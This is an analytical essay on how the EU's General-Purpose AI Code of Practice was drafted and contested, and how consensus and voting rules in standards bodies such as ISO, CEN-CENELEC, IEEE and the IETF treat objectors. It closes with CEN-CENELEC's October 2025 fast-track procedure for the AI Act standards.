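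The Commission's AI Office started with a public consultation, which closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions. It then appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise, experience and independence, including an absence of financial interests, among the criteria for selecting them. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The 13 experts wrote the code, with legal advice from the AI Office.

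About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They could question the chairs, speak in working group meetings, answer polls and send written comments. They did not vote, and the polls did not bind the chairs.

| Version | Published | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days |
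| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, including Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None |

The drafters were also short of time. Comments on the first draft closed three weeks before the second came out, so the 13 experts had only those weeks to deal with 354 submissions and revise the text. They admitted in the second draft's introduction that they had concentrated on clarifications and might not have reached the passages they left unchanged. A participant whose comment had no effect therefore couldn't tell whether the experts had rejected it or not yet considered it.

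The chairs gave companies that make general-purpose models an extra way to take part by holding separate workshops for them. The Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants. For the last round, the chairs also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build products on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a commentary by a human rights group, still criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

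Meeting developers separately made sense because they would have to carry out the measures and knew which tests were feasible. But they also had leverage that the other participants lacked, because only developers could sign the code, and without signatures it would have been of little use to the Commission. An advocacy group could embarrass the Commission by leaving but could not stop the code.

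### The list of systemic risks

The safety part of the code lists risks that every signatory must assess. Dropping a risk from this list affects much of what follows, because developers test for, reduce and report on the risks they have identified. In the table below, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Version | Risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
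|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" further risks, such as large-scale privacy infringements. How to treat abuse material and intimate images is an open question |
| Second draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of human oversight (now including automated AI research), manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories "commit to considering" them |
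| Third draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, manipulation | An appendix lists them for "potential consideration", now together with discrimination |
| Final text | The same four | Signatories must take them into account when they look for further systemic risks |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked participants how its list of risks should address abuse material and intimate images. The chairs responded in the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) by adding a second list of risks that signatories only had to consider. They kept discrimination on the mandatory list, but excluded cases where someone intentionally misuses a model.

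Critics of the third draft said that the chairs had downgraded fundamental rights and the protection of children. They were clearly right about discrimination, which had been mandatory in both earlier drafts. No draft had made abuse material or intimate images mandatory, but the third changed them from something a developer had to consider to something it might consider. That is still a loss, because under the earlier wording the AI Office could at least have asked a developer to show that it had considered them.

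*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which contains the final wording, requires developers to assess the four specified risks in every case. They must also list other risks their model could pose, based on the five types of harm named in the Act, one of which is harm to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, breaches of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Developers then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic.

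The final text restored the duty to look for these risks, but it did not put discrimination back among the risks that a developer must always assess. Suppose the model behind the recruitment software from the earlier examples tends to rank women lower, and thousands of employers use products built on it. Under the first two drafts, the model's developer would have had to treat this as a systemic risk. Under the third, it could have ignored the risk. The final text requires the developer to consider discrimination, but allows it to conclude that the risk isn't systemic and assess it no further. The developer has to describe this process in its report to the AI Office, which can then challenge the conclusion.

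### Outside evaluation of models

The European Commission's first draft required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. The chairs had not settled when such testing would be appropriate or which evaluators would count as suitable, and they asked participants about both.

In the second draft, a developer needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if at least one of two conditions applied:

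- It could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly itself.

If a developer met a condition but could not find a qualified assessor after a genuine search, it could rely on its own assessment, provided it explained why.

In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs describe the pressure behind this change. Some participants wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that there were still few qualified assessors and that the work could be onerous and unnecessary. They also feared that compulsory assessment would turn into a system of approval before release. The chairs responded by limiting when assessment was compulsory and clarifying that a developer could reject an assessor's recommendations if it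 recorded its disagreement.

The fear of needing approval also changed the timing of safety reports. In the first draft, developers had to send these reports to the AI Office before making the decisions the reports covered, such as releasing a model. In the second draft, the report was due by the time of release, and the chairs encouraged developers to send it two weeks earlier. That leaves the AI Office little chance to raise a problem before the public starts using the model.

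The first draft required a developer's report to match the material it had used for its own internal decision. Respondents warned that this could lead companies' lawyers to demand approval before staff even researched systemic risks, so the chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision. This was probably an improvement, because discouraging engineers from writing down their concerns reduces safety.

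The third draft required outside assessment before release unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe, which was close to the first condition in the second draft. Critics pointed out that the assessors would examine only the systemic risks that the developer had identified. The optional list therefore weakened this provision too, because no outsider would have to test for discrimination if the developer chose not to select it.

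The final chapter still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. Samwald and colleagues exempt a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. They also exempt a developer that looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any, but this developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

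A model with new abilities in biology would normally need outside testing, but a minor update to an assessed model often would not. WITNESS welcomed the requirement for independent testing but regretted that it was not stronger. This criticism is reasonable, because the developer is the first to judge whether an exception to the requirement applies.

Testing after release caused much less argument. Few respondents objected to it in the first draft, so the chairs made it more specific. In the second draft, they suggested that evaluators should get access to a released model within 30 days of asking and be free to publish their findings after a 60-day notification period. In the third draft, the chairs dropped these figures along with all the code's other "key performance indicators", and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final text still requires developers to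 give an "adequate" number of outside evaluators free access to their models, but this requirement is harder to check than a 30-day deadline.

### Reporters Without Borders and the joint letters

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that the group left over the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's overwhelming influence. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) quotes the group's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, as saying that the code did "not contain a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. He added that his organisation had not been heard.

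Bruttin was exaggerating somewhat, since manipulation was still on the mandatory list, but the drafts support part of his complaint. The first draft's entry on manipulation included election interference, misinformation and loss of trust in the media. The second kept election interference but replaced the other two with coordinated manipulation campaigns. A developer could reasonably have read the new entry as excluding news stories that a chatbot invents without anybody intending it, since these are not part of a campaign. The final text mentions false content and freedom of information among the examples of risks to consider, but the organisation had wanted concrete measures.

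*Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), focused on the optional list. CDT's European branch signed it alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society and others. The letter was addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and answers three arguments for the third draft.

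The first was that the code should be easy to follow, so it should build on the safety frameworks that many companies already had. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. This reply is strong because the code was supposed to implement a law, and existing practice reflects what companies find convenient.

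The second argument was that harm to rights mostly arises in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with it. The signatories answered that developers also influence these risks by training and adjusting models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine, which regulators check once rather than in every car that uses it. The comparison works better for some risks than for others. A developer can remove abuse images from its training data more effectively than any company downstream could. But it can't know how every employer will use a ranking of job applicants, so discrimination in hiring needs checks at both levels.

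The third argument was that, under the Act, systemic risks must arise from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and most of the listed rights risks do not. The Act's wording gives this some support, and smaller models can certainly produce abusive images. The signatories pointed out that the same definition names negative effects on fundamental rights, and that the Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. Both sides could quote the definition, which is a good reason not to settle the dispute by making a whole class of risks optional.

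The signatories could also cite some of the people who had negotiated the Act. On 25 March, its lead negotiators in the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen together with Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven members of Parliament among the letter's writers. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said had never been the intention. De La Feld reports that they also considered it undemocratic to reinterpret an agreed law through a code. Legislators' later statements about what they meant don't bind a court, but they came from the four political groups that had pushed the law through, so the Commission could hardly dismiss them as a fringe.

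The legislators were outside critics rather than members of the forum, but their intervention probably helped the civil society groups.

Several of them complained again in July, this time mainly about procedure. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they accused the Commission of allowing late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They also asked why most developers had reportedly received the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes.

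The texts support their complaint about transparency. The first draft committed developers to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions where necessary. The final chapter commits them only to publishing summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The allegation about who saw the final draft is harder to check. If it is true, developers had a last chance to ask for changes and other participants did not.

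Virkkunen responded publicly that the code had been "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and was "aligned with their needs". It made sense to stress this when inviting developers to sign, but it was unlikely to reassure anyone who thought the code favoured developers too much.

### Rightsholders and copyright

Authors, publishers and musicians objected to the code's copyright provisions. After the third draft, the major European copyright associations said in a joint statement that the text undermined the Act's objectives and contravened EU law, and that they could not support it. Helen Smith of Impala, which represents independent music companies, said the draft did not give creators the tools to enforce their rights when developers use their work for training.

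Much of the dispute concerned robots.txt, a small file that tells automated programs which parts of a website they may visit. Developers could follow these instructions fairly easily. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, explain that the file was not designed for reserving copyright and that rightsholders found it too limited. A newspaper, for instance, can use it to keep these programs off its own site but not away from copies of its articles elsewhere. The rightsholders did not agree on a replacement, however, which made it difficult for the chairs to give them one.

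The final text requires developers to follow robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable signals. They must also avoid bypassing paywalls, keep their crawlers away from sites known for piracy, and provide a channel for complaints. The first draft had only encouraged complaint procedures, so rightsholders gained something on that point. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, rightsholders acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

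The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, complained that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse for companies in the final version, which suggests that the gains were real.

### Companies that found the code too demanding

Companies objected mainly that the code went further than the Act. CCIA called the final version overly prescriptive, though it accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. It argued that signatories would carry a heavier burden than developers who complied in some other way. If so, the code would penalise the companies most willing to cooperate. The Commission, by contrast, promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

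*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, makes a better case. It supports the idea of a code but warns that complex rules draw on finite risk management resources without clearly adding value. Few people can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, and filling in forms leaves them less time to do it. This is a good argument for removing duplicate reports. It is less convincing against outside evaluation, which brings in people from other organisations, although the developer's staff still have to help them.

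The chairs partly met these objections. They dropped the performance indicators, gave developers a standard form for documenting their models, and promised simpler procedures for small companies. But when several European companies wanted the Act's deadlines for general-purpose models postponed, the Commission refused. CCIA also complained that companies had little time to prepare, which was a reasonable complaint because the final code appeared only three weeks before the duties began on 2 August 2025.

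### Which objections changed the text

Developers' objections to the first draft had the clearest effect, because the chairs recorded both the objections and the changes they made in response. The chairs cited developers' concerns to explain the limits on outside assessment and the later deadline for reports. Both changes were substantive and remained in some form in the final text.

The duty to consider fundamental rights probably returned because of the letters from civil society and legislators. Both groups asked for much the same change, and the final text includes part of it. The final chapter doesn't explain the reversal, so it is unclear which letter mattered more, or whether the chairs would have changed course anyway. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, claimed that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.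 He had an interest in saying so, but the changes between drafts are consistent with his claim.

Reporters Without Borders objected to both the text and the process. The final text moved slightly towards its position, but given the joint letters, this would probably have happened without its withdrawal. The withdrawal seems to have changed nothing about the process. The extra workshops for civil society were already planned when the organization left, and if the legislators were right about the final draft, developers kept their privileged access to the end.

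Participants who objected to a clause were generally more successful than those who objected to how the chairs worked. A chair can rewrite a clause in an afternoon, but the schedule left too little time to give everyone equal access to the drafters. Equal access would also have meant treating developers like any other participant while the Commission was trying to persuade them to sign the code.

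### Who signed and who refused

The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the code on 1 August 2025. The AI Office also invited developers to sign and published a list of signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere.

Not every signatory fully agreed with the code. Anthropic said that it advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles the company had long supported. Google signed with public reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Google evidently preferred signing a text it partly disliked to proving its compliance another way.

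Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act, which was also the trade associations' complaint. The Commission was offering signatories more legal certainty, but a company that believes the code exceeds the law may worry that signing will commit it to things no court would have required. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties, but it has no agreed way to show that it meets them.

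Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. xAI could sign one chapter alone because the final code came in three separate chapters. If the Commission had required companies to sign all three or none, xAI might well have refused the safety commitments too, so separating the chapters probably did more good than harm.

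### The code since enforcement began

During the code's first year in use, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

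ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a short guide from a Dutch organisation, calls the code the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance. Under its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. It expects other developers to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and may ask them for more information. Meta may therefore still be judged against a code it rejected. The code remains voluntary, but refusing to sign it is less attractive than it was when the Commission had no power to impose fines.

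The drafts stated that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law, and the code carries no presumption of conformity. A regulator can still find that a signatory followed every measure and broke the law, though the regulator would have to explain why the Commission had accepted the code as adequate.

In 2026 the Commission was still explaining the July 2025 text, and its interpretation of the measures on risk responsibility did not change signatories' commitments. The AI Office can arrange a review of the code as standards develop, and harmonised standards are eventually supposed to supplement it. The Commission could also approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU unless a qualified majority of member states objected. A developer's refusal to sign would then probably matter much less.

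WITNESS and other civil society groups want the three chapters updated separately. This seems sensible, since methods for testing models change faster than copyright law, and a dispute over music royalties need not delay a better test for cyberattacks. According to the third draft's preamble, signatories would also have to sign any update. If the Commission keeps this requirement, companies could negotiate again each time, and a company that disliked a stricter chapter could try to stay with the old version.

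## Deciding when there is consensus

The 13 experts who wrote the EU's code of practice could finish it without anyone else's agreement. A formal standards committee has a harder task because its chair has to decide that there is consensus before a draft goes to a vote, and then enough national bodies have to support the draft. A member's objection can go unaddressed at either stage.

### What the definition requires

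ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 2004 guide to standards vocabulary that CEN and CENELEC also use, defines consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

The Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the two organizations' rulebook for technical work, explain some of these phrases. In a letter, ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date the current edition would take effect. That edition replaces a separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, so it now governs the international work on AI.

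Opposition is "sustained" if members express it at a minuted meeting, maintain it, and cannot reconcile it with what the rest of the committee wants. If a charity can't afford to attend the meetings and only sends written comments, its opposition may therefore not qualify.

The opponents must also be an "important part" of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests those are. Suppose a draft covers recruitment software, and the only equality body among 40 members objects. That is 2.5% of the members, but a chair who counts interests instead may find that the people the standard is supposed to protect have rejected it. Counting interests fits the wording better, though the Directives don't require it.

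The explanation gives no test for whether an issue is "substantial". A missing limit on wrongful rejections probably counts as substantial and a misplaced comma doesn't, but members could argue at length about a clause on record-keeping. The chair decides this too, because responsibility for assessing consensus "rests entirely with the leadership".

A chair who finds sustained opposition must try in good faith to resolve it, but does not have to succeed. Under the Directives, sustained opposition is not a veto, so the chair can record it and carry on. If consensus on a revised committee draft is still in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating countries may be enough to move it forward.

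In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) also leave the judgment to the chair, who must be impartial and has no vote. In cases of doubt, a majority of the national members can decide, a lower threshold than the international one. But the committee must record sustained opposition from participating partner organisations as well as from countries, so a trade union body with that status could have its objection formally recorded even if the committee decided against it.

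### The vote on an international standard

Once the chair has found consensus, the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. Sustained opposition no longer matters at this stage, because the Directives apply that concept only to the committee's discussions. In joint ISO and IEC committees such as SC 42, each country has one vote. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries, those that have committed to taking an active part in the committee, are in favour.
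- No more than a quarter of all the votes are against.

The count excludes abstentions and any negative votes without technical comments. The same two tests apply to the final draft, which countries have six weeks to vote on.

The table below shows how a few votes can change the result in a hypothetical committee of 30 participating countries, 17 of which support the draft.

| How the others vote | Participating countries in favour | All votes against | Result |
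|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against, 6 abstain | 70.8% | 29.2% | Fails |
| Two of the 7 opponents abstain instead | 77.3% | 22.7% | Passes |
| Two of the 7 opponents give no technical comments | 77.3% | 22.7% | Passes |
| Two of the 7 abstain, but three countries outside the committee vote against | 77.3% | 32.0% | Fails |

In the original vote, the draft passes the two-thirds test but fails the one-quarter test. In the next row, it has the same 17 supporters but passes because two opponents abstain, which reduces the total from 24 votes to 22. One abstention would not have been enough, because a draft needs at least three votes in favour for every vote against, and six opponents would require 18 supporters.

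The two-thirds test matters only when non-participating countries also vote. If only participating countries vote, a draft with no more than 25% against must already have at least 75% in favour. Suppose the participating countries split 10 to 6 and ten non-participating countries all vote in favour. Only 23.1% of all votes are then against, but the draft still fails because just 62.5% of the participating countries support it. Non-participating countries can therefore help block a draft, but they can't get one approved unless two-thirds of the participating countries support it.

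Opponents who vote down a draft standard may still see its text published. After a failed enquiry, the committee can propose a revised draft as a Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document for subjects that are still developing. This needs two-thirds of the participating countries' votes, with no one-quarter limit on votes against, so the original 17 to 7 would be enough. A buyer could then write the specification into a contract as easily as a full standard.

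### Giving reasons and answering comments

A country that finds an enquiry draft or a final draft unacceptable must vote against it and submit technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary must contact the national body within two weeks. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees. A negative vote on a proposal to start a new project also needs a justification, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether it is a good one. CEN-CENELEC require a justification for every negative vote on a final draft, but don't specify that it must be technical.

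Requiring reasons is sensible because a committee can't easily fix a text without knowing what is wrong with it. The rule also makes it harder for a country to block a standard just to protect a local company. But some serious objections to AI standards are not technical. A complaint that companies dominated the drafting would probably not count, even if it were well founded. An objection about fundamental rights is more likely to count if the country attaches it to a clause. For example, "The draft neglects women" might not qualify, but a request to limit the difference between the rejection rates for women and men should. A charity may therefore need an engineer's help to get its objection counted.

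ISO and IEC do not let a country vote for a draft on condition that the committee changes it. A country that wants one more amendment must either vote against a text it mostly likes or vote in favour and hope the committee accepts its comment.

Most comments are considered most fully before the first vote. Countries usually have eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. If the secretariat proposes to move on without a meeting, two participating countries can force one by disagreeing. After the enquiry vote, a working group usually reviews the comments and revises the draft. The secretariat then prepares a report that reproduces each comment with the secretariat's observations, and the central office of ISO or IEC sends it to the national bodies. The committee must make "every attempt" to resolve the negative votes, though it can respond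 to a comment by explaining why it rejected it.

Technical changes are no longer possible once the final draft is out, so a late objection can defeat the draft but can't improve it. If the draft passes, the committee keeps any comments for the next review, which may be up to five years away for a first edition. The European formal vote works in much the same way, except that it allows limited technical changes in exceptional cases. Attending early is therefore valuable, but it is also what small organisations find hardest to pay for.

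Europe also limits campaigning while a draft is out to vote. Members may not formally discuss the draft in official meetings or circulate their positions through the official IT systems, so delegates who want other countries to vote against it have to persuade them elsewhere. This is easier for a company with offices in ten countries than for a charity with three employees.

### Two charities in a committee of twenty

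Counting votes by country also hides disagreement within each country. Suppose a mirror committee has 20 members, including two charities that object to a draft standard on recruitment software because it sets no limit on wrongful rejections. The other 18 members support the draft, so the national body votes in favour without comment, and the international record shows no opposition. If the same thing happened in 24 countries, the recorded result would be 24 votes to none, even though 48 charities had objected.

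The national body did nothing improper, since it had one vote and 90% of its committee wanted to use it in favour. But it could have kept the objection visible by sending the charities' comments with its vote, which the Directives allow. The working group would then have had to address the objection, even though the country supported the draft.

The national body could also have abstained, as the Directives encourage countries to do when they lack a national consensus. Whether two objectors out of 20 are enough to prevent consensus again depends on whether the chair counts members or interests. If the charities are the only members who speak for rejected applicants, one could reasonably argue that the country has no consensus.

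However, abstaining does not always help objectors. In the earlier example, the two opponents might have abstained because their mirror committees leaned against the draft but couldn't agree. Both countries would have followed the advice, and the draft would have passed as a result. Under the one-quarter rule, an abstention that removes a vote against matters three times as much as one that removes a vote in favour.

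The charities can also record their opposition in other ways. In Europe, experts in a working group serve in a personal capacity, so a charity's expert can object there even if her country later votes in favour. At ISO, organisations with liaison status, such as Consumers International at SC 42, can comment directly on a committee draft. The committee should try to resolve their comments as well as those from countries. These objections don't change the national vote, but they make it harder for a chair to claim that nobody objected.

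### Weighted votes in Europe

CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more influence. CEN requires at least 55% of the votes to be in favour, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and 71% of the weighted votes, where each country has a fixed weight, from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

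For a joint committee such as JTC 21, the rule depends on which organisation leads the project. CEN published the draft of EN 18286 and the record of its formal vote, so CEN's rule probably applied.

When the European Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the AI Act, the organisations count the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that a change in EU law made this necessary. If the EEA members approve a standard, the organisations adopt it even if the full membership rejects it, so Britain and Turkey can vote against an AI Act standard but can't block it.

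If only the full membership approves, the outcome is "pending". The committee advises the technical board, which tries to reach consensus. If the board can't, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote.

Suppose all 34 members vote on a standard under CEN's rule, and only Germany, France and Austria oppose it. In the EEA count, 26 of 29 countries (89.7%) are in favour, but they have only 64.7% of the population, so the standard narrowly fails. It passes the count of all members, where its supporters have 74.3% of the population, so the result is pending. Under CENELEC's rule, the same votes would give the standard 79.6% of the weights in the EEA count, and it would pass both counts. In an ISO vote, three opponents out of 34 would be far too few to stop it.

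Weighting votes by population can be defended, because a harmonised standard affects more people in Germany than in Malta. But the German delegation's weight reflects the country's 83 million residents, not their opinions on recruitment software. If a charity loses the argument within Germany, none of that weight supports its position.

### Ballot groups at IEEE

At IEEE, the people or organisations in a ballot group vote directly, without going through a national body. IEEE's model procedures for working groups (IEEE, 2024) require the ballot to balance different interests, such as producers and users, so that no single category dominates. Under IEEE's long-standing rule, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. If the 30 voters in the earlier example were an IEEE ballot group, the draft would fail with 17 votes for and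 7 against, and pass with 17 for and 5 against, as it would at ISO.

The two charities would do better here in one respect, because the record would show their negative votes, but they would still lose by 18 to 2. An older edition of the rules, IEEE SA's *IEEE-SA Standards Board Operations Manual* (2019), provides for one or more successive ballots, with or without comments. A further ballot lets voters reconsider after reading the objections. The draft then goes to IEEE's Standards Board. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require at least 75% of the voting members present to approve it.

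A balance rule works only if the organisers know whom participants work for. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires participants to disclose their employer and any other affiliations at meetings and when they vote. Those who give false or misleading information lose their membership or voting privileges. Committees must also watch for and immediately report signs that one company or interest is dominating the work. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted similar disclosure at JTC 21, where consultants don't have to name their clients. IEEE's rules suggest that a standards body can require substantial disclosure without driving companies away.

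However, disclosure doesn't settle how to classify people. Consultants would be as hard to place in a ballot group as they were in the counts of JTC 21's members.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership and tries to avoid voting. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. Pete Resnick's memo *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains that the chair should ask whether the group has properly considered every objection. People sometimes hum for or against a proposal in meetings, but Resnick treats the hum as a way to start a discussion, not as a decision.

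On his account, a group may lack rough consensus with 100 people in favour and five against, if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. It may also have rough consensus with five in favour and 100 against, if the 100 only repeat a point that the group has already answered. This makes it harder for a company to win by sending more employees. The group can acknowledge a drawback and decide, with reasons, to accept it, so it does not have to satisfy every objector.

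The two charities would probably get their best hearing under this rule, because the chair could not dismiss their objection just by pointing to the other 18 members. They are less certain to get a better text. Engineers can test a claim that a network protocol will lose data, and a good test may persuade both sides, but no test can show how many wrongful rejections a society should tolerate. The chair would have to decide whether "small firms could not afford a stricter limit" answers the charities' objection or only outweighs it, and the charities could reasonably dispute that decision.

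### What the rules protect and what they hide

| Rule | What it protects best | Dissent it tends to hide | Dissent it tends to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Any group of countries with more than a quarter of the votes | Minorities within a country | Complaints that the committee discounted an objection as non-technical |
| CEN and CENELEC | Countries with large populations | Minorities within a country, especially a large one | Complaints from small countries and from members outside the EEA |
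| IEEE | Balance between categories of interest | Differences within a category | Disputes over how to classify voters |
| IETF | A lone objector with a good argument | The number of people who dislike the result | Disputes over whether the group really answered an objection |

Votes with fixed deadlines are quicker because the secretariat can count them on the closing day, while a search for rough consensus may go on as long as somebody has a new argument. A failed vote can still send a draft back for months of revision, but fixed deadlines give the organisers some control over the timetable, which matters when companies are waiting for a standard before a law takes effect.

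None of these rules gives a small civil society group a reliable way to stop a text. That is defensible, because any member that could block a standard alone, including a single company, could refuse to let it pass until its demands were met. A more realistic aim would be to put the group's opposition on record. National bodies could publish a short statement with each vote, listing the kinds of members who objected and why. The two charities would still lose, but a regulator reading the standard would know that they had objected over wrongful rejections.

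Such statements would take little effort, but they might make some companies more guarded in national meetings. Identifying objectors only by category, such as "consumer group" or "software supplier", would reduce that problem. Members who want more than a record of their objection must use the appeals procedures, which the Directives also offer to members whose sustained opposition was overruled by the chair.

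## Changing the procedure to meet a deadline

Standards bodies may not have enough time to reach consensus before a law's fixed starting date. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the work of committees such as JTC 21, changed the procedure for the AI Act's standards while the experts were still drafting them. Several of the people leading the drafting asked the boards to reverse the decision.

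### How the standards fell behind

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to adopt them, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by JTC 21's secretariat. The experts spent the first 14 months working towards a law that the EU had not yet published. In *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Kroet gives the target as August 2025 and reports that CEN-CENELEC admitted the work would run into 2026.

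The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start that month, so a standard delivered at the deadline would have left companies no time to apply it. By September 2025 the secretariat expected the first standards in the second half of 2026.

The secretariat blamed the novelty and complexity of the standards, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the European Commission and found fault with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

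According to ETUC, Working Group 2 had already set aside contributions on a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner. It planned to return to them in 2026.

### The October 2025 package

The boards acted twice. On 30 September they stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the comments from the public enquiries on the requested standards. They adopted the larger package at their meeting of 14–16 October, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. It had two main parts, as CEN-CENELEC described them:

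- **Small drafting groups.** The boards asked JTC 21 to have a few "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry.
- **Publication without a formal vote.** If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it straight away. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

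The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

CEN's ordinary rules already allowed a committee to skip the formal vote after a four-week consultation, unless the consultant who checks drafts against EU law had made a criticism that the committee had not resolved. The new measure approved this in advance for a whole set of standards and put off the comments. ETUC described the measure as permission to skip the vote, while the boards' statement reads more as if the vote would be skipped automatically after a positive enquiry.

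### Which chances to object disappeared

| Stage | Ordinary procedure | Under the package |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts in the working group can contest wording as it develops | For six drafts, a small group finishes the text and the others make final comments |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote, and anyone can comment through them | Unchanged |
| Revision | The working group considers the comments and can change the text | After a positive vote, comments wait for the next version |
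| Formal vote | National bodies vote on the revised text | None after a positive enquiry |
| After citation | Member states and the European Parliament can formally object | Unchanged |

The drafting group deprives outside experts of influence early on, when the text is easiest to change. They can still point out a bad clause, but they no longer hear the arguments for it or offer an alternative while the group is undecided. The words "already active" also favour people whose employers pay for their time.

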